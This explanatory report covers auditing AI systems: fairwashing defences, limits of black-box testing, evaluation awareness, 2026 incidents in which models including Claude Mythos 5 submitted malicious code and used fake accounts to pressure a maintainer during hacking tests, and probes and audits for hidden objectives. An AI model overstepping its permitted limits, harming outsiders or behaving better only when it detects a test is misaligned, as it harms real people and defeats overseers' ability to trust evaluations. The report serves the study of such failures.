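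One defence is to compare the lender's answers with what the auditor would expect. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) suppose that the auditor has her own labelled cases and accepts only answers within a set distance of those labels. She assumes that any honest lender's model would be that close. The labels have to be private, because a lender that knows them and her tolerance can defeat the defence completely by choosing answers that look both fair and plausible. If the labels are private, the lender's best strategy is to change as few of its real answers as it can while closing the fairness gap, and hope that the result still looks plausible.

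How often the auditor detects the change depends on her labels. If they show no gap between groups, fair answers look normal and, in theory, she has no chance of detecting it. As the distance from her labels to the nearest fair set of answers approaches her tolerance, the probability of detection approaches 1. For this calculation, the researchers assume that the lender's real model is equally likely to be anywhere within the tolerance, because the auditor has no further information about it. In lending, she would also need a private and reliable record of who repays.

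An auditor who has a second source of the model's own answers needs to know less about what the right decisions are. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, compares answers from an official audit channel with those the company gives ordinary users. For a lender, the second source might be decision letters that applicants have received.

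The two sources rarely match perfectly. The letters might omit an applicant's sex, for instance, and the auditor might have to guess it from the name. If her matching method is right with probability p, an honest lender will show a mismatch with probability 1 − p. If the lender alters a fraction g of its audit answers, that becomes

g × p + (1 − g) × (1 − p)

Suppose p is 94.2%, as it was for the names in the researchers' experiment, and the auditor compares 127 answers. She should expect about 7 mismatches from an honest lender, with a less than 5% chance of more than 12. A lender that altered one answer in ten would produce about 19 mismatches. In the experiment, which used American income data, 127 comparisons out of 750 queries were enough to detect manipulation 70% of the time.

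This defence assumes that the second source shows what customers get and that the company can't tamper with it. The auditor also has to estimate the error rate p from outside data, such as a census. If the company supplies the estimate, it can overstate p and pass off false answers as ordinary mismatches.

### Hiding the questions

The auditor can also mix in applications whose true answers she already knows, perhaps because somebody has submitted them through the lender's public website. Suppose that she collects 1,000 answers, half from each group, and the lender alters 50 of them, enough to hide a gap of 10 points. If she knows the true answers to 50 of the 1,000, chosen at random, the chance that all 50 escaped alteration is

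(950/1000) × (949/999) × … × (901/951) ≈ 0.072

So she has only about a 7% chance of missing every alteration. A single mismatch is enough to show that something was altered, provided that the true answers are reliable and the model always gives the same answer to the same application.

The check is much weaker against a smaller fraud. Hiding one percentage point takes only five alterations, and she would miss all of them about 77% of the time. The check also weakens if the lender can recognise the known applications. If it identifies 10 of the 50 and answers those honestly, its chance of avoiding detection with 50 alterations rises to about 12%.

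Godinot and colleagues' 2026 protocol makes cheating harder by hiding from the lender which applications the auditor will check. The lender and the auditor first agree on a large pool of applications, and the lender's model decides all of them. The lender then sends a cryptographic digest of the decisions, which prevents it from changing them later. The auditor retrieves a random selection of the decisions using private information retrieval, which lets her read database entries without the owner learning which ones she chose. The method adds very little computing, and the lender reveals no more decisions than in an ordinary audit.

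The researchers tested the idea on the credit-card data, where the gap between men and women was 2.8 points and the lender wanted to hide half of it. In an ordinary audit of 6,750 answers, the lender had to alter 38. When the selection was hidden in a pool of 13,500, the researchers assumed the lender would alter 152, enough to remove the gap from the whole pool. If the auditor knew 50 true answers and the lender had an 80% chance of failing to recognise each one, hiding the selection raised her chance of catching the lender from 20% to 36%.

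That is a real improvement, but it depends on how much risk the lender will take. The researchers' theorem gives a number of alterations that is enough to pass with high probability, but fewer might be enough. A lender that accepted a roughly even chance of failing could alter 76 answers in the pool, the same share as in the ordinary audit, and the auditor would still have about a 20% chance of catching it.

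The protocol also requires a pool of applications that resembles the lender's real applicants, and a regulator with the power to make the lender take part. One auditor may struggle to find enough realistic applications. Several auditors could combine their results, but Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) that this creates another opportunity for fraud. In their example, two dishonest auditors out of 22 could make a model with a 23-point gap appear fair by reporting invented counts. They propose collecting results in rounds and giving less weight to an auditor whose reports are inconsistent with her earlier ones.

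### Checking the model in service

If the regulator keeps a copy of the certified model, she can test the lender's service directly. She draws fresh applications at random from those the lender receives, sends them to both the copy and the service, and compares the decisions. If the certified model always gives the same answer to the same input, one difference shows that something has changed. If 300 decisions all match, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the service differs from the certified model on fewer than 1% of such applications. The lender must not be able to recognise her applications, or it could send them to the certified model and everyone else's to another.

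Companies also use language models as classifiers, including for financial risk, and a language model may answer the same question differently each time. The regulator then has to compare two distributions of answers. Suppose the certified model approves an application 70% of the time and the model in use approves it 60% of the time. With 10 answers from each model, the expected difference in approval rates is about half its standard error, so the regulator probably couldn't tell the models apart. With 400 from each, the expected difference is about three times its standard error.

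Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a test of this kind for longer texts in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). It compares how similar answers are between two sources with how similar they are within each source. The two similarities should be about equal if both sources use the same model. The researchers tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public, and 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of the published weights.

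The tested model and the one in use can differ without fraud. The provider might have compressed the model to save money or corrected a fault, and the law may or may not require a new assessment after such a change. Even if the two models match, customers may not get the behaviour that the regulator saw, because the model could behave differently when it detects signs of testing.

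## Language models that can tell a test from real use

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised an emissions test. During a laboratory test, a car runs on rollers through a standard sequence of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. When the software detected signs like these, it ran the exhaust controls fully, and the car met the limit for nitrogen oxides. On the road it weakened the controls, and emissions reached up to 40 times the limit. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust gases while the cars drove on ordinary roads, and repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed it.

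Language models can also respond to signs of testing, such as a fictional company name or a task that looks like a puzzle. A model shows evaluation awareness if its behaviour depends on such signs. It might have learned to be careful around some feature that is more common in tests than in real use. This can happen without anyone programming it, and even if the model has no concept of a test.

### What a finite test can identify

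Santos-Grueiro proves a theorem about such models. In his framework, a hypothesis about a model describes how it would respond at every point in every possible conversation, given any signs of testing. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The assessor observes the model in only a finite set of conversations.
2. A model's behaviour may depend on signs of testing.
3. There are two hypotheses under which the model behaves identically in every tested conversation and differently in some others.

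So no test confined to those conversations can show which of the two hypotheses is true. A pass shows only that the model is one of those that would have produced the same record.

The proof is short because the third assumption is almost the same as the conclusion. It doesn't require evaluation awareness, since the toy lender's Models A and B satisfy the other two assumptions without reacting to signs of testing.

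Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem conditional and accepts that tests remain informative. The theorem does not show that evaluation awareness is common, or that a model that passed a test probably has it.

A simulation in the same paper shows how different two such models can be. A program has to cross a 10-by-10 grid without stepping into lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails along a bridge, but only half of the layouts in use have them. One version always takes the safe route. Another takes it only where there are guardrails and otherwise tries a shortcut, because its objective also rewards saving steps. Santos-Grueiro ran each version 100,000 times in each setting.

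| Version of the program | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the safe route | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the safe route only beside guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

Testing on ten layouts drawn at random from those in use would almost certainly distinguish the two versions, since the one that takes shortcuts has only about a 0.1% chance of passing all ten. Testing on more layouts with guardrails would not distinguish them.

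Santos-Grueiro also describes a program that has no tendency to take shortcuts but needs the guardrails to behave safely. Its test record would look the same. The certificate would be false in either case, but to fix the program, the developer would need to know which kind she had.

### How far behaviour can change

The same paper contains a more encouraging result, which limits how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and use. Let V be the largest difference between the probability that the model acts in some particular way in a test and the probability that it acts that way in use. Then

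V ≤ √(2I)

where I is the mutual information between the signs available to the model and the setting it is in. It measures how much those signs reveal about whether the model is being tested, if tests and use are equally likely beforehand. If the signs reveal nothing, I is 0, and the model's overall pattern of behaviour has to be the same in both settings. If they settle the question, I is ln 2, or about 0.69. The formula then gives 1.18, which is no limit at all, because a difference in probability cannot exceed 1.

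On the grid, the presence or absence of guardrails gives I = 0.216, so V is at most 0.66. The actual difference in failure rates was 0.48. A simpler limit is closer to that figure. If the best possible guesser, seeing everything the model sees, could tell tests from use with accuracy a, then

V ≤ 2a − 1

Someone who guesses "use" whenever the guardrails are missing and "test" otherwise will be right 75% of the time, which gives a limit of 0.5.

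Under these formulas, a harmful behaviour could be 2 percentage points more common in real use than in the test even if the best guesser is right only 51% of the time. That difference is twenty times the failure rate that AILuminate allows for its top grade. Keeping it within 0.1 points requires an accuracy of at most 50.05%. The surest way to achieve this is to draw the test inputs at random from real use, which the rule of three also requires. This is feasible for a chatbot with a record of past requests, but much harder for a model that acts on other people's computers, because the assessor usually has to simulate those computers.

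People who set out to hide a behaviour from a test can succeed, as Santos-Grueiro demonstrated with a small language model.

### A trigger that is rare in tests and common in use

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how wrong an assessor's estimate of risk can be when test inputs differ from those in real use. He compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on inputs containing some trigger. The unsafe model need not recognise the test. His example triggers are abusive language from a chatbot's users and snow in front of a driverless car. Either may be rare in the test data but common for some customers.

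The assessor sends random test inputs to one of the two models and estimates its average loss in use, on a scale from 0 for harmless to 1 for the worst outcome. Whatever method she uses, her average error for at least one of the models will be no less than

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

where

- ε is the probability that a random test input contains the trigger,
- δ is the probability that a random input in use contains it,
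- L is the difference in average loss between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it,
- m is the number of independent test queries.

Suppose the trigger appears in one test input in 100,000 (ε = 0.00001) and one real input in five (δ = 0.2), L is 1, and the assessor sends 10,000 queries. The chance that none of her queries contains the trigger is 0.99999^10,000, or about 0.905, so the minimum error is 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045.

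The factor of 4 comes from having to choose between two possibilities. Suppose the safe model's loss is 0 and the unsafe one's is 0.2. An estimate below 0.1 is off by more than 0.1 if the model is unsafe, and so is an estimate above 0.1 if it is safe. When no query contains the trigger, she can't tell from the record which model she has. Her average probability of landing on the wrong side of 0.1 is therefore at least half of 0.905, or about 0.45, which makes her average error at least 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045.

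To find the trigger with 95% probability, the tester needs about ln(1/0.05)/ε queries, where ε is the probability that a test query contains the trigger. This is the rule of three solved for the number of queries, and here it gives about 300,000. An automated test of a chatbot can be that large. But if she could draw inputs from real use, where one in five contains the trigger, she would need only 14 queries.

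The 0.045 is a worst-case error, which applies to whichever of the two models the assessor estimates less accurately. If she has reason to believe that only 5% of candidate models have such a trigger, she can estimate a loss of 0 after a clean test and be wrong by about 0.009 on average. The formula also assumes that she samples blindly, but an assessor could easily think of snow and abusive language and test them directly.

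Srivastava has a separate theorem for an assessor who chooses each query based on earlier answers. It assumes that a random rule scatters the triggers over all possible inputs, so earlier answers don't help the assessor find them. The minimum error is then (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is only about 0.000002 with the same numbers, because randomly scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in use as in tests. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a resourceful assessor would miss a trigger that appears in a fifth of real requests.

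### An attack on a real software project

Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted less in tests than on the road. A language model may instead behave worse when it thinks it is in a simulation, because nobody can be hurt there. This is dangerous if the model is actually in real use.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well several advanced AI models could hack. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Mythos 5 ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

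In the most serious run, a model submitted malicious code to an open-source software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no harm. Across all the models, AISI found 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges, according to its technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

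Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas" in its written reasoning. AISI at first could not tell to what extent the model had believed the situation was fictional (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident without an internet connection (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

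During a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work, then continues from it. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the malicious code was submitted and replaced wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another program invented plausible responses to its actions. Separately, the researchers asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

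With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements. An explicit section telling it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. An assessor who had only asked questions would have concluded that the maintainer was safe.

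Other models had the same inconsistency as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often continued the attack in circumstances where they answered that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in three models.

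Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It often cited the maintainer's use of AI coding tools, though many programmers use them. In some answers, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although the model came into use in June 2026. Every clearly faulty reason the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. They describe this as a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that training encouraged it by rewarding completed tasks, but they had too little information about the training to confirm this.

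### Four more incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In one case, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

In July, Anthropic said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic considered that claim too strong because it relied on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single results from the incident, without the rest of the record, they were much more likely to see signs of a real system. In replays with clearer evidence that the system was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm,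 but it behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it had nearly the same name as the fictional target. In replays, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was several years old left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%, so a more realistic test would have made little difference for this model. Clearer limits had a large effect. With a banner forbidding access, the rate fell to 23%, and in those cases the model mostly read without changing anything. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

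In another case, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that the target was real. But when Anthropic reran the model from that moment, it backed away only about 5.5% of the time. Someone who saw only the original run would have greatly overestimated how likely the model was to stop.

### What the tests before release had found

Anthropic writes that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The audits had found milder versions of the same faults, which Anthropic had reported, but they did not show how serious the faults could become. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 made excuses for fixing prices, a practice it had earlier described as unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had recklessly searched for login details.

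Anthropic's tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted limits. A model given such an exercise has to give up or break the rules, and it may never face that choice in an ordinary exercise that can be solved within the rules. Anthropic has since added such a scenario to its standard tests, but it expects that other gaps remain.

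In another evaluation from this period, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four earlier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed case. This was useful evidence about sabotage by those models, but they did not test whether the models would attack strangers when a task became impossible.

Once assessors knew what behaviour to look for, they could find it before a model's release. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release test of an OpenAI model. AISI ran the test entirely in simulation, with the model's safeguards against hacking turned off, and found that GPT-6 Astra carried out these attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

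### Fewer attacks and more suspicion

Järviniemi and colleagues used the same test to compare eight models. In each of its 100 varied scenarios, a model has a hacking exercise with a stated target and a record of failed attempts. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why they stopped when they did.

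| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
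| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it could not find a way to succeed. It might therefore attack more often where attacking is easier. The replays of the July incident support this. They began with the attack already under way, and GPT-5.5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued it, while Opus 5.5 never did.

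Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less. They also mentioned much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, but it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. A model can evidently recognize such a test without mentioning it.

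The output of OpenAI's models more often expressed suspicion that their surroundings were fake. GPT-6 Astra's output included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for each of the other models. The statement was correct, because another program was inventing the results.

If a model treats a task as a likely test of its alignment, it may behave better than it would in use, and the test would understate the danger. The test could instead overstate the danger if the model treats its surroundings as simulated and attacks more freely. These effects could partly explain both the improvement in Anthropic's models and the deterioration in OpenAI's. Even in a simulation, however, GPT-6 Astra's attacks broke the rules of the exercise.

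Järviniemi and colleagues cannot confidently attribute the newer Anthropic models' lower attack rates to better alignment, since a model that behaved well only because it recognised the test could have had the same rates.

A rough calculation shows how often newer models would have to recognise the test for recognition alone to explain their low attack rates. Suppose that recognising the test always prevents an attack, and that a newer model would otherwise attack in 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 did. To reach Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3%, it would have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs. If it recognised the test in only 80%, it would still attack in 12% of runs, forty times the observed rate. So either the newer models recognise the test almost every time, perhaps often without saying so, or they really are less inclined to attack in these scenarios.

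Anthropic favours better training as an explanation for the fall in attacks, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement with AISI. Anthropic has some direct evidence, because models given more alignment training showed less biased reasoning on a test that it had kept out of training. This supports a real improvement in reasoning, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in attacks came from that improvement.

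A more direct approach would be to make the test harder for the newer models to recognise and see whether the attacks return. The replays did something similar by adding evidence that the maintainer was real. That evidence changed Mythos 5's answers but not its attacks, so the model does not seem to have attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated. But Mythos 5 rarely suspected an alignment test, so this result does not show what the newer models would do if they stopped suspecting one.

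### What realistic tests still predict

Despite these problems, Mythos 5 was the most dangerous model in both the simulated tests and the real incidents. In Anthropic's own version of the impossible hacking exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. It was also much more dangerous than either in AISI's scenarios. In the real incidents, Mythos 5 produced the most serious run in AISI's July incident and was involved in the most worrying of Anthropic's four incidents.

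The rates are much less reliable than the ranking. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attacked in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's test and in 1% or less in AISI's. The two tests counted somewhat different actions, but the gap is still too large to treat either figure as the rate in real use. The ranking also depends on the situation. When Anthropic reran single decisions from its real incidents, Opus 5 held back every time at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but it almost never held back at a similar point in the internal research model's record.

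Both comparisons also came after the incidents, and their designers knew what they were trying to reproduce. They show that a simulation can bring out behaviour that has already occurred outside a simulation. The pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra is closer to a prediction, but checking it would require a record of how often the model behaves this way in use.

AISI advises assessors not to dismiss a failure in a realistic test because the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Models wrote the same thing while attacking real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's September 2026 safety report (system card) for GPT-6.1 Sol, in which the company reported such suspicions in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Such a remark is therefore weak evidence that the model would have behaved better in real use.

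A pass is harder to interpret. Opus 5.5 never attempted delivery in 100 scenarios, each run three times. Since repeated runs of one scenario are not independent, it is safer to count 100 tests than 300, and the rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 3% on the rate of attempts. That limit applies to new scenarios AISI might generate the same way. Extending it to real hacking work requires evidence that Opus 5.5 would behave the same way without the signs that made it suspect a test.

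## Looking inside the model: outside evaluators at AI companies

If Opus 5.5 behaved well only because it suspected a test, its internal activity might reveal this, though its outputs in that test would not. Stephen Casper and colleagues made the general case for looking inside models in a 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor with white-box access can search for harmful inputs more efficiently, retrain a copy of the model, and study how it processes an input. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see material outside the model, such as its training data and the developer's own test results.

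*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes two of the levels of access between black-box and full white-box. In one, an assessor sees only some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. In the other, she can run any calculation on the model but cannot copy its weights, which reduces the risk of theft. Tlaie and Farrell argue that inspecting a model's internals can reveal harmful abilities regardless of the setting in which the model is used, but the evidence for this is mixed.

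### What a probe adds to a pass

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations. A researcher records the activations for texts with known labels, such as honest answers and lies, and finds weights that make a weighted sum of the activations high for lies and low for honest answers. The probe then scores new text as the toy lender scored applicants, and flags the text if the sum exceeds a threshold.

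Two models with the same outputs can have different intermediate values. The lender's program with a switch calculates 5 times the third feature even when the switch is off, while Model A never does. An assessor who can read the intermediate values will notice this difference.

A probe can therefore change odds that a test leaves unchanged. In the pool of candidate models, passing the test left the odds that a model was safe rather than hidden-unsafe at 16 to 1. Suppose a probe fires on 90% of the hidden-unsafe models and 5% of the safe ones. If it doesn't fire, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, and the odds of safety rise to 152 to 1. If it fires, the odds fall to slightly worse than even.

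The 90% and the 5% are hard to know. To measure the first figure, a researcher needs models or answers she already knows are bad, so she usually has to produce them herself. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, did this for lies in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). On their test sets, the probe scored a random deceptive answer above a random honest one between 96% and 99.9% of the time. When they set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones.

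The researchers still considered the probe too weak to be a robust defence. One reason is that lies may be rare. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, then 100,000 answers contain 100 lies, and the probe catches at least 95 of them. It also flags about 1,000 honest answers, so only about 9% of the answers it flags are lies. The probe may also miss lies unlike those the researchers staged. And if a developer keeps adjusting a model until the probe flags nothing, that result becomes weaker evidence, just as a test score does when a developer trains on the test.

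### How many samples a probe needs

Srivastava gives a formula for estimating a model's average loss in use with a probe that detects whether an input has activated the model's hidden trigger. The assessor runs the probe on m random inputs from real use to learn how common the trigger is. She also marks the model's answers to m random test inputs to learn how harmful it is with and without the trigger. According to Srivastava's theorem, it is enough that

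m ≥ 18/(γ²r²) × ln(12/η)

where

- γ is the quality of the probe, which is the share of triggered inputs on which it fires plus the share of other inputs on which it stays silent, minus 1,
- r is the largest error in the average loss that she will accept,
- η is the probability of a larger error that she will accept.

A probe that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of input has γ = 0.9. If r and η are both 0.05, the evaluator needs about 49,000 inputs of each kind with this probe, and about 158,000 of each kind with a poorer probe that has γ = 0.5.

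The first half of the method is sound. If the probe fires on 23% of real inputs, she subtracts the 5% expected from false alarms and divides by 0.9, which gives a trigger rate of 20%. The second half fails when triggers are rare in the test. If one test input in 100,000 contains the trigger, there is about a 61% chance that none of the 49,000 test inputs does. She would then have no observations of what the model does when triggered, and no calculation could make up for that, so the theorem's 95% reliability guarantee cannot hold. She could fix this by running the model in isolation on real inputs that made the probe fire.

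Srivastava's method also requires her to know how accurate the probe is. Suppose it catches only half of the triggered inputs, but she believes it catches 95%. It will fire on 14% of real inputs, and she will estimate a trigger rate of 10% when the true rate is 20%.

Finally, the evaluator needs random samples from real use, but if she has those, she may not need a probe. If she can mark the model's answers reliably, about 740 samples are enough to estimate its average loss to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, by the inequality behind Srivastava's proof. Hidden triggers don't invalidate this estimate, because they appear in random samples as often, on average, as in real use.

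The best argument for relying on behavioural tests is that the failure rate on new inputs from a known source depends only on what the model outputs. A buyer who wants to know how often eye-screening software will misread photographs from her own clinic doesn't need the software's activations. Probes are more useful where nobody can draw a realistic sample, or where a person reading the model's answer can't tell that it is harmful.

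### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can test whether internal access helps by hiding a fault in a model and asking people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from the programs that grade answers during training, even by exploiting those programs' mistakes, and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

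Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send inputs and read outputs, and it failed. The successful teams used several methods, including searches of the training data, attempts to trick the model into revealing the objective, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can often name. Because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, the result does not show that the others succeeded because they examined activations.

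In a later experiment, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested the tools separately. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a quiet preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to admit to it, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 56 models.

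The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour.

| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
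| Forcing the first words of an answer, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Altering activations to encourage honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts for the target, and without it the three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The techniques don't require access to the target model's internals, but they require more control over the input than an ordinary chatbot user has.

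The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the weaker method of training against confessing, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models with the stronger method. In the hardest group, which combined the stronger method with example conversations, no tool of either type added more than 2.1 points.

Results for individual models were also mixed. One model criticised AI regulation whenever somebody discussed a specific law. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which picked out features related to AI governance. But forcing the first words of the model's answers worked in 15 of 16 attempts. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and none of the white-box tools helped find this.

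These results partly reflect the investigator's limits, because it often failed to use what a tool had found. For a model that cheated on impossible programming problems, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of such problems, yet the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Models released since then might be better investigators. The scoring was also generous, since one right guess in ten counted as a success and nobody measured how often the investigator would report a fault in a model that had none planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that develop in more diffuse ways.

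Black-box tools are not always enough either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

### Several explanations of one network

Some researchers want to go beyond probes and explain the steps by which a network reaches its answer, then use that explanation to judge how it will behave in other situations. But this approach faces its own version of the problem of behaviourally identical alternatives. Maxime Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that several different internal explanations can fit the same network's behaviour, even in small networks that compute simple logical functions.

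Consider a network that answers yes if exactly one of two conditions, A and B, is true. It might check that at least one is true and then rule out the case in which both are, or it might check separately for A without B and B without A and answer yes if it finds either. Both procedures give the right answer in all four cases. The activations may not show which one the network uses, because it has many neurons and a researcher can choose which groups of them to treat as the steps. Méloux and colleagues found that more than one account of a network's procedure could pass the usual tests, which include changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes as the account predicts.

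That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a model by explaining how it works, but less so for an assessor who wants a warning sign. She needs a reading that has reliably distinguished good models from bad ones, not the only correct explanation.

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that its tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has good reason to want the tools to work, since the company already uses some of them to monitor its models.

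### Evaluators inside the companies

In March 2025 Tlaie and Farrell described evaluations on a developer's premises as the best format but not yet feasible. Within two years, two of the largest developers began allowing them. On October 15, 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

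Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators are to see that material and publish their reasoned conclusions instead. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto what they publish, but can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

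METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, shows how much that exception can matter. It examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR writes that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Outsiders therefore know roughly what kind of evidence is missing but have to trust METR about the evidence itself.

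The evaluators could not settle every question even with access to the evidence. Much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

The access let METR disagree with Anthropic on a specific point. METR reviewed the section on AI that automates research in Anthropic's August risk report, using a private version of the report and other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, a view nobody could have reached from the models' answers to a fixed test set.

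OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. A Chinese news brief, 钛媒体's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估*, reports that they can consult internal models, source code and training data. But each works within an agreed scope. Six people from Apollo have four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine whether training rewards this behavior, whether tests can elicit it, whether it occurs when the company uses models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests.

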